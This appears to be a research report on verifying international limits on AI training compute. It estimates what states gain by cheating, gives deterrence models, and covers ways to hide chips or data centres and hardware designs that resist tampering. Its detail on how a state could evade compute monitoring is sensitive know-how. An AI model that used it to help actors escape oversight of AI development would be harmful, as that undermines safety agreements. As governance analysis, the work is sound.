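If a pause instead requires the owner to switch chips off, a state with 300,000 idle H100s loses $2.25 billion a year as they age. If it secretly runs a third of them, it recovers $750 million worth of computing a year. This estimate is rough because it uses prices from a market without a pause.

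Total investment in AI chips is an even worse estimate of what a state could gain by cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each had cost as much as an H100, their owners would have spent about $600 billion. Most of that money pays for work that a cap would still allow, such as running finished models for customers.

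Revenue is more relevant, but only the extra revenue from the forbidden model counts, minus the cost of serving customers. As an invented example, suppose a country's AI companies sell $50 billion of services a year, and a secretly trained model would raise sales by 20 per cent for one year before foreign rivals caught up. If serving the new customers cost half of the extra $10 billion, the gain would be $5 billion, or a tenth of the industry's original annual sales. The companies would also keep most of that money, even though the state took the risk.

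The state would have to sell the model to earn any of this, and foreign experts would wonder how a model trained within the cap had become so good. The state could credit better algorithms, which would be hard to disprove from outside. It could also keep the model hidden and use it to improve legal products, which would earn less but carry less risk.

### The part that doesn't

The military or strategic value of a lead has no market price. It depends on what the model can do, how long the lead lasts and whether the rival responds in time. A model that finds flaws in a rival's computer networks might be useful for a few months, until the rival builds a similar one. A model that could speed up weapons research or AI research itself might give its owner a lasting advantage, but nobody knows how large a training run that would take.

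The spending figures can't fill this gap. A government that pays $3 billion for a cluster presumably expects at least that much benefit, but the benefit might be a hundred times larger. The commercial gain may be a fair guide to whether a small breach of a generous cap is worthwhile. But if a breach might decide which country leads in AI, the strategic value could be so large that a state would hardly consider the cost of the attack.

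### How much hidden compute would matter

For a training cap, the amount is simple to calculate. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the strictest limit, 10^24. Another sets the limit at 10^25, and the other two set it at 10^27. This table gives the time a hidden cluster would need to reach each limit at 40 per cent of peak speed, and includes the 10^26 example for comparison.

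| Hidden H100s | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A verifier of the strictest cap would have to watch for a thousand chips running for a month, but under a cap of 10^27 operations it could ignore a cluster of that size. The two looser proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

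Researchers have less to say about what a state could gain by cheating on a pause, because that depends on what a small project could achieve while larger ones were stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on thousands of chips running for several months, but that scale is the paper's chosen scope, not a derived threshold for danger. Cankaya asks his readers what scale of evasion would matter and leaves the question open.

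In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to a deal called Plan A, which delays *superintelligence* (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) until 2040. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate is given with 80 per cent confidence and assumes that both countries do their jobs competently.

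The comments give the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That is more than 7 per cent of the chips in Epoch's count, so the scenario must be based on a far larger world stock by the time of the deal. Applying the percentages to Epoch's count gives about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. Even 20,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in five months.

People disagree about whether such a project would matter under Plan A. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, because about 99 per cent of AI computing would be in large data centres that states could declare. The plan lets the open projects keep adding chips while it restricts new algorithms. One commenter objects that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million human brains, if a brain needs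 10^15 operations a second. On that view, a secret project might reach superintelligence however much more computing power the legal projects had. The claim that a covert project would fall behind also depends on legal projects continuing, since under a complete halt the hidden chips would put the cheater ahead.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed cap on computing gets weaker with time. Harack, Trager and colleagues make several deliberately pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*, including that this could happen quickly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are less worried because they expect the same algorithms to help whoever has the most computing, so an agreement that governs the largest projects could leave small ones alone. This is reasonable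 if the legal projects can use their lead to defend against the small ones, but a pause would stop them from building that lead.

Aarne and Petrie think that breaking rules on training would take a large number of compromised chips, but that a few would be enough to break some rules on using or *fine-tuning* (adjusting) an existing model. The strictest of the four proposals limits fine-tuning to 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s could perform in 29 days. A cheater might need to break only one device to smuggle a powerful model out of a protected system, in which case giving each chip its own key would add little protection. None of these works estimates how many hidden chips would defeat a ban on a particular use, and the number surely varies. A cyberattack might need only a few copies of a model, while a propaganda campaign aimed at a whole country would need many more.

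### The undeclared data centre

A state could cheat without tampering with its declared chips by buying 10,000 more for $300 million and running them somewhere the verifier doesn't know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large such a site could be before someone found it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

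Those figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they consider the upper end difficult. They acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The cheater could also split the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that many separate clusters of about 5,000 chips could train a model together. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, and each cluster would draw roughly 5 MW, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. The chips could also go into existing buildings, since about 500 data centres already have more than 10 MW of capacity. The paper recommends tracking the chips themselves.

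Harack and colleagues likewise assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, but this is another of their pessimistic assumptions, not a measured result. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes more optimistically that several detection methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation would stay secret. More sites require more staff, deliveries and network traffic, any of which could expose the project, but "highly unlikely" is a strong claim when the most careful size estimates allow for a hidden site of 10,000 chips.

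Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide chips on the seabed. It could manage the power and cooling for 100,000 H100s in 75 to 100 sealed pods covering 1.7 to 9 hectares. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat from pods running at a depth of about 35 metres, and a hydrophone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up their sound.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and many network repairs need a person to unplug something. The builder would also need a ship that can lay the power cable, and there are perhaps 20 to 30 of these in the world. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier. They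 give no cost for any of these sites, so the chips are the only part of a hidden data centre with a firm price.

### Untraced chips and stolen models

The hidden site needs chips that no registry has recorded. Epoch traced 15.7 million of its 20.2 million chips to a company. Another 1.1 million are in China with no known owner, and 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million untraced. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since one state is unlikely to hold every missing chip.

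New supply is easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. But smugglers could divert finished chips, and Aarne and Petrie say that widespread smuggling followed when the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. Smuggled chips presumably cost more than the list price, though the verification papers don't give the markup.

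A state could also steal a model that someone else has trained. According to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, thieves could take closely guarded models from today's top data centres, and probably from the most advanced ones under construction. Stealing a model requires no training, so the state stays within a training cap and has no illicit training on its own chips to conceal. But theft can only bring it level with its victim, so theft is most attractive to a state that is behind and does little for the leader. RAND's budget levels don't give a price for a successful theft.

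### Why the cheapest route sets the limit

A rational cheater would compare the costs of these routes before paying to break chips. Suppose it wants to use 10,000 GPUs. Attacking the servers with interposers would cost less than $4 million on the earlier estimate, so the declared chips are the weak point for now. If better memory encryption blocked that attack, the cheater would have to break each GPU, which would cost $1 billion in total in the earlier invented example. A hidden site with $300 million of new chips would then be cheaper, and the chips would still have some value afterwards.

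In this example, making the declared chips harder to attack is very useful until an attack costs about as much as the hidden site. Raising the cost of an attack from $1 billion to $10 billion would add almost nothing, because the cheater would already have chosen the hidden site. The verifier would do better to spend the money on tracking chips and finding buildings. If that worked, making the declared chips more secure would become worthwhile again.

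A cautious state could pay more for the method that is less likely to be detected. A satellite or an informer might find the hidden site, while a small team working inside a declared data centre might go unnoticed.

The declared chips' resistance to attack matters most for an agreement with a high cap. A state that needs 1,000 chips to break a 10^24 cap can probably hide them, so even perfect TEEs wouldn't protect that agreement. To break a 10^27 cap within a year, it would need about 80,000 chips, which are much harder to buy and hide, so it may have no practical choice but to use chips it has declared.

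### A model of when cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie analyse the strategic gain but do not estimate its monetary value. Their report is the third in a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (*flexHEGs*). A flexHEG is a proposed security processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that could prove how the chip was used or block uses that break agreed rules.

In their model, two states have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. When one discovers the other's cheating, the agreement collapses and both race to develop the most powerful AI. The authors set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning the race is worth w, while losing it is worth nothing. With probability d the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. If there is no catastrophe, the first to cheat wins with probability p. Neither state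 has a reason to cheat as long as

w × (1 − d) × p < 1

The table shows how confident of winning a state would have to be before cheating paid.

| Value of winning (w) | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% | 38% |

Aarne and Petrie prefer the case where w is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent. The agreement then holds unless a cheater's chance of winning reaches about 74 per cent, and they think quick detection would keep it below that.

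They set w at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in direct proportion to their size would put w between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. They base the risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because they expect a race to be more dangerous than the average future, and because the survey question left out lesser disasters.

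The result depends heavily on w. When w is 4, a state would cheat even with only an even chance of winning the race. Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if d exceeds 1/w, but this shortcut doesn't follow from their formula, under which d must exceed 1 − 1/w. The two conditions agree only when w is 2. With w at 4 and d at 30 per cent, cooperation would be stable under the shortcut, yet racing with an even chance of winning is worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 1.4, which is more than cooperation is worth. Their 74 per cent figure comes from the correct formula and isn't affected.

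The paper acknowledges that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, and that correcting this could make cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to 68 per cent. The threshold also falls if a state thinks its rival may already be cheating, because it then values the agreement at less than 1. At a value of 0.9, the threshold is 67 per cent.

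In the model, the strength of the hardware affects p. A cheater caught within weeks has almost no head start, so p stays near 50 per cent, but one that can forge attestations for two years may have a decisive lead before the race begins. Aarne and Petrie see a particular danger in hardware that enforces rules automatically, because a state that bypassed it could use its chips without limits while its rival's chips remained restricted. If the attack required manual work on every chip, the advantage would grow slowly, but a software flaw could remove the restrictions from a whole stock of chips at once.

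The risk of catastrophe protects the agreement only because the cheater would suffer too, and only if the cheater believes in the risk. A verifier can't learn what a foreign leadership thinks from a survey of researchers, and a government that put the risk at zero would cheat at 67 per cent instead of 74. In the model, all the danger comes from the race that follows discovery, but a secret project could cause a disaster before anyone discovered it, especially if its staff couldn't ask outside experts to check their work. A government that took this seriously would have a reason not to cheat even if it were sure of never being caught. The reason would be much weaker for a small breach, such as a slightly oversized model for commercial use, because few people would expect that to end in catastrophe.

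## How much attack cost would deter cheating

A state that considers cheating has to weigh the value of the breach against the cost of the attack and the risk that the verifier finds out. A simple model of the decision needs four quantities:

- **G** is what the breach is worth to the state if it stays hidden.
- **C** is the cost of the attack, which the state pays whatever happens afterwards.
- **p** is the probability that the verifier detects the breach in time to do something about it.
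- **L** is what the state loses in that case, for example through sanctions or the end of the agreement.

The state gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL − C

Complying is worth zero on this scale. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

C > (1 − p)G − pL

which is the same as

p > (G − C)/(G + L)

In a hypothetical case, G is $20 billion and L is $30 billion. The table shows how much the attack would have to cost to deter cheating at different chances of detection.

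| Chance of detection (p) | Attack cost needed to deter (C) |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than $20 billion |
| 10% | more than $15 billion |
| 25% | more than $7.5 billion |
| 40% | any positive cost |

If the verifier has no chance of noticing, an attack deters cheating only if it costs more than the state would gain. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, the expected gain and expected loss cancel out, so even a trivial attack cost makes cheating a net loss. A state that cheated anyway would still have a 60 per cent chance of success.

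### Why detection counts for more than cost

If better chips raised the cost of an attack from $200 million to $1 billion, the chance of detection needed to deter the state in the invented case would fall only from 39.6 to 38 per cent. Raising the chance of detection by one percentage point therefore deters the state as much as adding $500 million to the cost of an attack. The interposer campaign against 10,000 GPUs would cost less than $4 million on the earlier estimate, which lowers the required chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

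Attack cost matters more when it is close to the gain from cheating. In the earlier invented example, an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of the GPUs it touched would cost $56.2 billion for a cluster of 100,000. That exceeds the gain, so the state would not cheat even if nobody were monitoring it. An attack cost of $1 billion would also deter the state from breaking a rule if doing so were worth only $750 million. Both conclusions hold only if the state has no easier route, such as a hidden data centre.

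Hardening a chip can also raise p, and this may be its main value. A harder attack takes more people and time, and produces more failures and traces. Suppose each person who knows about a secret attack has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance of exposure would be about 4 per cent for a team of 20 working for two years, and about 45 per cent for a team of 200 working for three years. At $200,000 per person per year, the larger effort adds $112 million in salaries, which hardly changes the decision. The 41-point rise in the chance of exposure deters as much as adding about $20 billion to the cost of the attack.

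The 0.1 per cent is a guess, and colleagues on a secret project aren't really independent, because the same security service vets and watches them all. A defector's rumour isn't proof, either. Still, the example shows why a chip maker's estimate of what an attack costs in dollars could leave out most of what would deter a state from trying it.

The number of machines matters in the same way. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examined one in every thousand newly made devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. By the same arithmetic, if a prover had altered 1,250 servers, inspectors would have a 71 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. If they recognised the alteration only one time in ten, the chance of detection would fall to about 12 per cent. If the attack left no trace, as KU Leuven says of Battering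 RAM, the chance of detection would be zero. A design that made every attack leave a trace, without raising its price, would therefore help more than one that doubled the price but let the prover remove its equipment cleanly.

### The covert adversary

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) gives a precise model of a cheater who fears exposure. It studies how parties who distrust one another can compute a result from their private data without revealing the data. Cryptographers had usually assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A *semi-honest* party follows the rules but studies the messages for secrets, while a *malicious* party may break them in any way. Protection against semi-honest parties takes little computation but is weak, and protection against malicious ones was too slow for most uses.

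Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate opponent, the *covert adversary*, which will break any rule but wants to avoid being caught. They thought this described many business, political and diplomatic settings, where a cheater couldn't accept the embarrassment and loss of reputation. They assume only that the adversary weighs the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating, so it may still cheat if the benefit is large enough.

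Their protocols guarantee a minimum risk of being caught, called the *deterrence factor*. With a factor of one half, the chance that a cheater is exposed is at least half the chance that the cheating would succeed. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the program that both have agreed to run. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct, and uses the remaining copy. If the first party tampers with one copy out of ten, it escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened. With a further safeguard for the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor of one half and ten give about nine-tenths.

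Cankaya applies the idea to compute agreements. As a worst case, he assumes that both governments collude with all their domestic companies and have the best hackers in the world. He argues that verification still doesn't need perfect security everywhere, because a state that wants to remain in the agreement also wants to keep its cheating secret. Unlike an open attacker, which can keep trying, a covert one is exposed the first time it fails, so the verifier can add layers of detection until the risk is no longer worth taking. Cankaya's goal is a system in which evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. His rule for deterrence is that the chance of detection times the loss from being caught must exceed the expected gain. The rule has no separate term for the cost of the attack.

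The analogy is limited because nobody can prove a value of p for a data centre, where it depends on informants, the skill of inspectors and attacks that only the prover knows about. Aumann and Lindell can prove their deterrence factor against every possible strategy, given standard assumptions about the encryption. The threat of exposure after a single failure also deters a state much less if it has already rehearsed the attack a thousand times on its own servers.

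The inequality optimistically assumes that a state loses G when the verifier detects the breach. This matches the strictest of the cryptographers' three definitions, in which a cheater who is caught learns nothing. In a weaker one, the cheater may keep what it learned, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. A state that has finished training a forbidden model can likewise copy and hide the weights. In the invented case with a $1 billion attack, the required chance of detection rises from 38 to 63 per cent if the state keeps the full benefit of the model, and to about 48 per cent if it keeps half. Catching a training run halfway through is therefore much more useful than proving a year later that it took place.

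### Published answers to how secure is enough

The attack cost needed to deter cheating depends on how openly the owner is prepared to cheat. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to tamper with the chips. In a covertly adversarial setting, it will tamper if it can hide it, and in an openly adversarial one, it will tamper even if others find out. The report argues that *tamper evidence*, which makes interference visible afterwards, could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.

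*Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) applies this distinction to different uses of flexHEGs, the sealed security processors proposed for AI chips.

| Use of the hardware | Adversary | Possible scale of the attack | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation of AI companies | Covert | A small number of trusted employees | Tamper evidence |
| Verification of a treaty | Covert | Hundreds of specialists | Tamper evidence |
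| Enforcement of a treaty by the chips themselves | Covert or open | Thousands of experts | *Tamper response*, which disables the chip during an attack |

They treat a state as covert in the second case because nobody needs a verification system to notice open defiance. The employee numbers also reflect the risk of exposure, since a company that fears whistleblowers will tell few people. Their example of corporate cheating is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped alter cars so that they incorrectly passed emissions tests. That is more people than a cautious company would involve, so a verifier can't assume that large conspiracies will always collapse before they do damage.

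In an appendix to the same report, Petrie and Aarne address the question "How Secure is Secure Enough?" They answer that the cost of getting around the system should outweigh the benefit "for most actors in most circumstances". They would combine hardware protection with intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, and judge the combination by whether it changes a potential violator's calculation. They give no figure for the cost of an attack. O'Gara and colleagues ask for protection against attackers up to the level of states, but they don't give a figure either.

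Deterring "most actors" is a reasonable standard for regulating hundreds of companies, but it gives less assurance in a treaty between two states, where one undeterred government is enough to break the agreement.

Petrie and Aarne compare their standard to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with deterring secret violations through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Soviet leaders expected a large gain and little chance of a penalty, which fits the inequality better than it fits Petrie and Aarne's argument.

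### When the gain has no price

The invented case assumes a gain, G, of $20 billion, but nobody knows what a lead in AI is worth. The inequality can be used without dollar values. If the attack costs little compared with the gain, the required chance of detection depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 91% |
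| Half | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One and a half times | 40% |
| Four times | 20% |

Aarne and Petrie similarly avoid prices by valuing a win in an AI race relative to continued cooperation. They add that replacing a wide range of good and bad outcomes with a single probability of a very good or very bad outcome doesn't change the conclusion.

This deals with the problem of measurement, but the gain might still be enormous. If a leader believed that the winner of the race would dominate the world for a century, ordinary sanctions would seem small, perhaps less than a tenth of the gain. The verifier would then need to detect more than nine breaches in ten, and no realistic attack cost would make up the difference. To balance such a gain, the state would have to expect a loss of the same kind, either because its rival would resume development and might win, or because the race would end in disaster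 for both.

### What the leaders believe

A state acts on its own estimate of p, which can be wrong. Suppose the verifier would detect a $1 billion attack half the time, but the leadership puts the chance at 20 per cent. The leaders expect an average gain of $9 billion from cheating, when the true average is a loss of $6 billion. Knowing the true odds would have deterred them, but they cheat, and there is an even chance that the agreement collapses.

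Advisers have reasons to make the risk sound small, particularly those whose laboratory would carry out the attack. Successful rehearsals could also make them overconfident, because a state can test its interposer on a spare server without learning whether one of its engineers will defect.

The verifier can correct some of this by demonstrating what it can find. For example, the two states could stage trial violations at agreed sites and publish how many the monitors discovered. Fully disclosing how the monitoring works would help the prover evade it, so the verifier would want to show results but keep some methods secret.

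Secrecy doesn't have to weaken deterrence. Because the expected value is linear in p, a leader who thinks p is equally likely to be 10 or 70 per cent should act as if it were 40 per cent. A leader who particularly fears the worst outcome would be more cautious. But a hidden capability deters leaders only if they suspect it exists, even if it would catch them cheating.

### Weak penalties and late ones

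Detection deters cheating only through the response to it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and acknowledge that they don't specify what should follow or what would make it a deterrent. In the invented case, if an attack costs $1 billion, it takes a 38 per cent chance of detection to deter a state that expects the full $30 billion loss. The required chance of detection rises to 54 per cent if the state thinks the verifier has only an even chance of carrying out the penalty, and to 95 per cent if it expects no penalty beyond losing the forbidden gain.

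A threat to end the whole agreement over a small violation is hard to believe, because the verifier would lose the agreement too. Aarne and Petrie's model doesn't distinguish between small and large violations, which they list as a limitation. Smaller penalties for smaller violations would be more credible. They also think an agreement could survive some violations if the cheater hadn't gained too much of an advantage. The cheater could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust, although discovering one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

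Cheating can also become harder to deter as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the time a country has to act on a secret advance its *response window*. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. On Gan's illustrative figures, where computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years into it.

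The shorter window lowers p, the probability of detection, even if the inspectors are just as good as before. If they had a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project, they would find it 46 per cent of the time over 12 months, but only about 25 per cent of the time over 5.74 months. In the $20 billion case, any positive attack cost was enough to deter cheating at the start, but after two years the attack would have to cost more than $7 billion. The verifier also needs part of the window to respond, so the required cost would be somewhat higher.

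In Gan's model, a country will support the agreement only if the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than the country gains from cooperating. Under this condition, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. At the start, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

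Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal, has a pause of five years, nearly twice as long as the cheaper monitoring allows. Gan assumes the national payoffs and takes much of the timetable from the same scenario, so the result isn't a forecast that Plan A would fail. It also depends on letting the stock of chips grow, and freezing the number of chips would remove most of the effect. But it is believable that deterrence weakens as a pause goes on, because a penalty that arrives after the cheater has won doesn't deter it. The same hardware and inspectors may therefore protect the first year of a pause better than the third.

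Gan also asks whether a country would respond to cheating. In the model, a government that discovers cheating in time restarts development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and danger. A government that had come to fear AI more than it feared its rival might not restart, and a rival that knew this would expect to lose less if it were caught.

### Leaving in the open

A state can also leave the agreement openly, which makes detection irrelevant. If the agreement only verifies what chips do, the attack cost is then zero, because nothing stops the owner from using its chips as it likes. Aarne and Petrie warn that both sides would still hold large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they could turn to forbidden work at once. A state will refrain from leaving openly only if it prefers the agreement to the race that would follow.

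The worst case for a state is a rival that cheats in secret until it is ahead and then leaves the agreement. The threat of ending the agreement does little to deter such a rival, because it already plans to leave. If TEEs make secret cheating difficult, they can still limit the damage, since the rival will have no large head start when it leaves.

Attack cost matters much more if the chips themselves enforce the rules. A state that left the agreement would have to remove the restrictions from every GPU it wanted to use. But it could employ thousands of experts without worrying about defectors, so the risks of a covert attack would no longer deter it. At $80,000 per GPU, the figure in the earlier invented example, removing the restrictions would cost more than buying new chips, if someone would sell the state unrestricted ones.

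### Violations that look like faults

A server that sends a wrong value might be cheating or broken, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A mismatched fingerprint could come from tampering, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. Detection deters cheating much less if the prover can blame malfunctions, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

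Large clusters produce many faults that have nothing to do with cheating. Petrie and Aarne quote Meta's finding that confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run. The other 22 per cent comes to about 92 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about ten a day without a confirmed hardware cause. Most of Meta's were presumably ordinary software or network trouble, and an interruption isn't the same as a failed attestation. But a prover that needed an excuse could point to many such interruptions.

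A state could also choose an attack that it could explain away if caught. Petrie and Aarne expect companies trying to evade domestic rules to do this, either by looking for firmware flaws that offer plausible deniability or by tampering with a few devices that they could report as lost.

In the inequality, p must be the chance that the verifier both notices a breach and can prove what it was. If the verifier notices 80 per cent of breaches but can prove only 40 per cent of those, p is 32 per cent, which is too low to deter the $1 billion attack.

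False accusations weaken deterrence from the other direction, because they make compliance less attractive. If an honest state has a probability f of suffering the penalty anyway, complying is worth −fL instead of zero, and the condition becomes

p > (G − C + fL)/(G + L)

In the invented case, the required chance of detection rises from 38 to 44 per cent when f is 10 per cent, and to 50 per cent when f is 20 per cent. A verifier that punished on suspicion to make up for weak evidence would therefore have to catch a larger share of real cheaters to achieve the same deterrence.

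Cankaya proposes testing the system before using it, so that both sides know which false alarms to expect and what causes them. They should then agree on a series of steps that reveal progressively more information until the investigation finds error or malice. The series might start with a request for an explanation, continue with an inspection of the affected servers and, if the prover refused, require it to shut down part of the cluster. He leaves the details open and asks specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification for advice. Each step would need a deadline, since a prover that could spend six months blaming cosmic rays for an alarm might use up the whole response window.

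In Aumann and Lindell's basic cryptographic model, an honest party that catches another party cheating can't prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its own data, and that a dishonest party can't forge to frame an innocent one. The paper argues that public humiliation or legal consequences would deter cheaters much more than private detection, so a small chance of being caught could be enough. In a compute agreement, proof that can be published would help persuade allies and neutral states to join sanctions, which would increase L.

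A signed log that contradicted other records might not provide such a certificate, because a signature identifies a key but not who used it. Once everyone knows that a laboratory can extract keys from servers, a prover faced with a false log bearing its own signature can claim that a foreign spy stole the key to frame it. The prover would find it much harder to explain away an interposer that inspectors from both countries found together, attached to a running server.

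## Purpose-built tamper resistance or guarded access

A prover can defeat commercial TEEs because it has unlimited time alone with chips that weren't designed to resist it. Engineers could build hardware that is, or the two states could agree that the prover will never be alone with the machines. Researchers have drawn up detailed designs for both, but nobody appears to have tested either in a working data centre.

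### A sealed enclosure and a second processor

The most developed plan for hardening the device is the flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts. A *secure enclosure* surrounds the AI chip, its memory and its other components. Inside the enclosure, a *guarantee processor* monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, checks them against agreed rules and signs the results.

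The enclosure's wall could contain a fine wire mesh. Drilling or cutting through the wall would change the mesh's electrical properties, and sensors would detect the change within milliseconds. The device would then erase its secret keys, including the one that signs reports. If a prover opened the case, the accelerator might still run, but it could no longer prove anything about what it did.

The device could also avoid storing the key at all. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers using a *physically unclonable function*, which derives the key from tiny irregularities in a component. If that component is the mesh, damaging it destroys the key. This needs no battery, whereas active sensors have to keep running when someone unplugs the machine. But deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also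 passes through the chip's circuits whenever the device uses it, and an attacker with a probe or laser on those circuits might read it there.

With a guarantee processor, the verifier would no longer have to rely on the CPU's report, which the prover can forge. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the processor directly on the data path into and out of the accelerator, a position they call an *interlock*. It could then treat the accelerator as a black box and count its work without trusting NVIDIA's firmware. It would also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure, so an interposer outside would record only ciphertext. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units would take about 3 per cent of its computing power.

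Sharing keys inside a cluster could make the cluster easier to attack. To save time, each device in this design would give the same temporary key to all the devices it sends data to. An attacker who compromised one device could use the keys it held to read or fake messages from its neighbours. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device also sign its traffic from time to time with a private key that it never shares.

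### What a certified security module proves

Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules that erase their keys when opened. The United States government certifies such devices under the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four levels. At level 4, a device must detect an attempt to get through its casing from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures.

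Four devices had the level 4 rating in April 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines, according to Petrie and Aarne. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This is a better record than commercial TEEs have, but a verifier can't rely on the certificate alone, for three reasons.

A laboratory tests the device against a list of requirements but doesn't publish what an attack would cost. A verifier needs to know that cost, especially per device, to judge whether a state could break a whole cluster.

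The certificate also doesn't cover whether what the device signs is true. A bank's module protects the bank's key and signs whatever the bank's authorised computers send it. If a prover attached a level 4 module to a GPU server, the module could keep its key safe and still sign false logs from a compromised CPU. The flexHEG design avoids this by giving the guarantee processor its own access to the data.

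The makers of these modules reveal little about their defences, because secrecy makes the modules harder to attack. A device that two rival states had to trust would need a design that both could examine, so it would lose some of that protection.

Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG enclosures to withstand "even highly-motivated nation states". In their technical report, Petrie and Aarne concede that such attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. This cost, c in the formula for attacking a cluster, is therefore as uncertain for the best sealed modules as for a GPU.

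### What anyone has built

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post. That is less than half the budget RAND assigns to a single OC4 attack.

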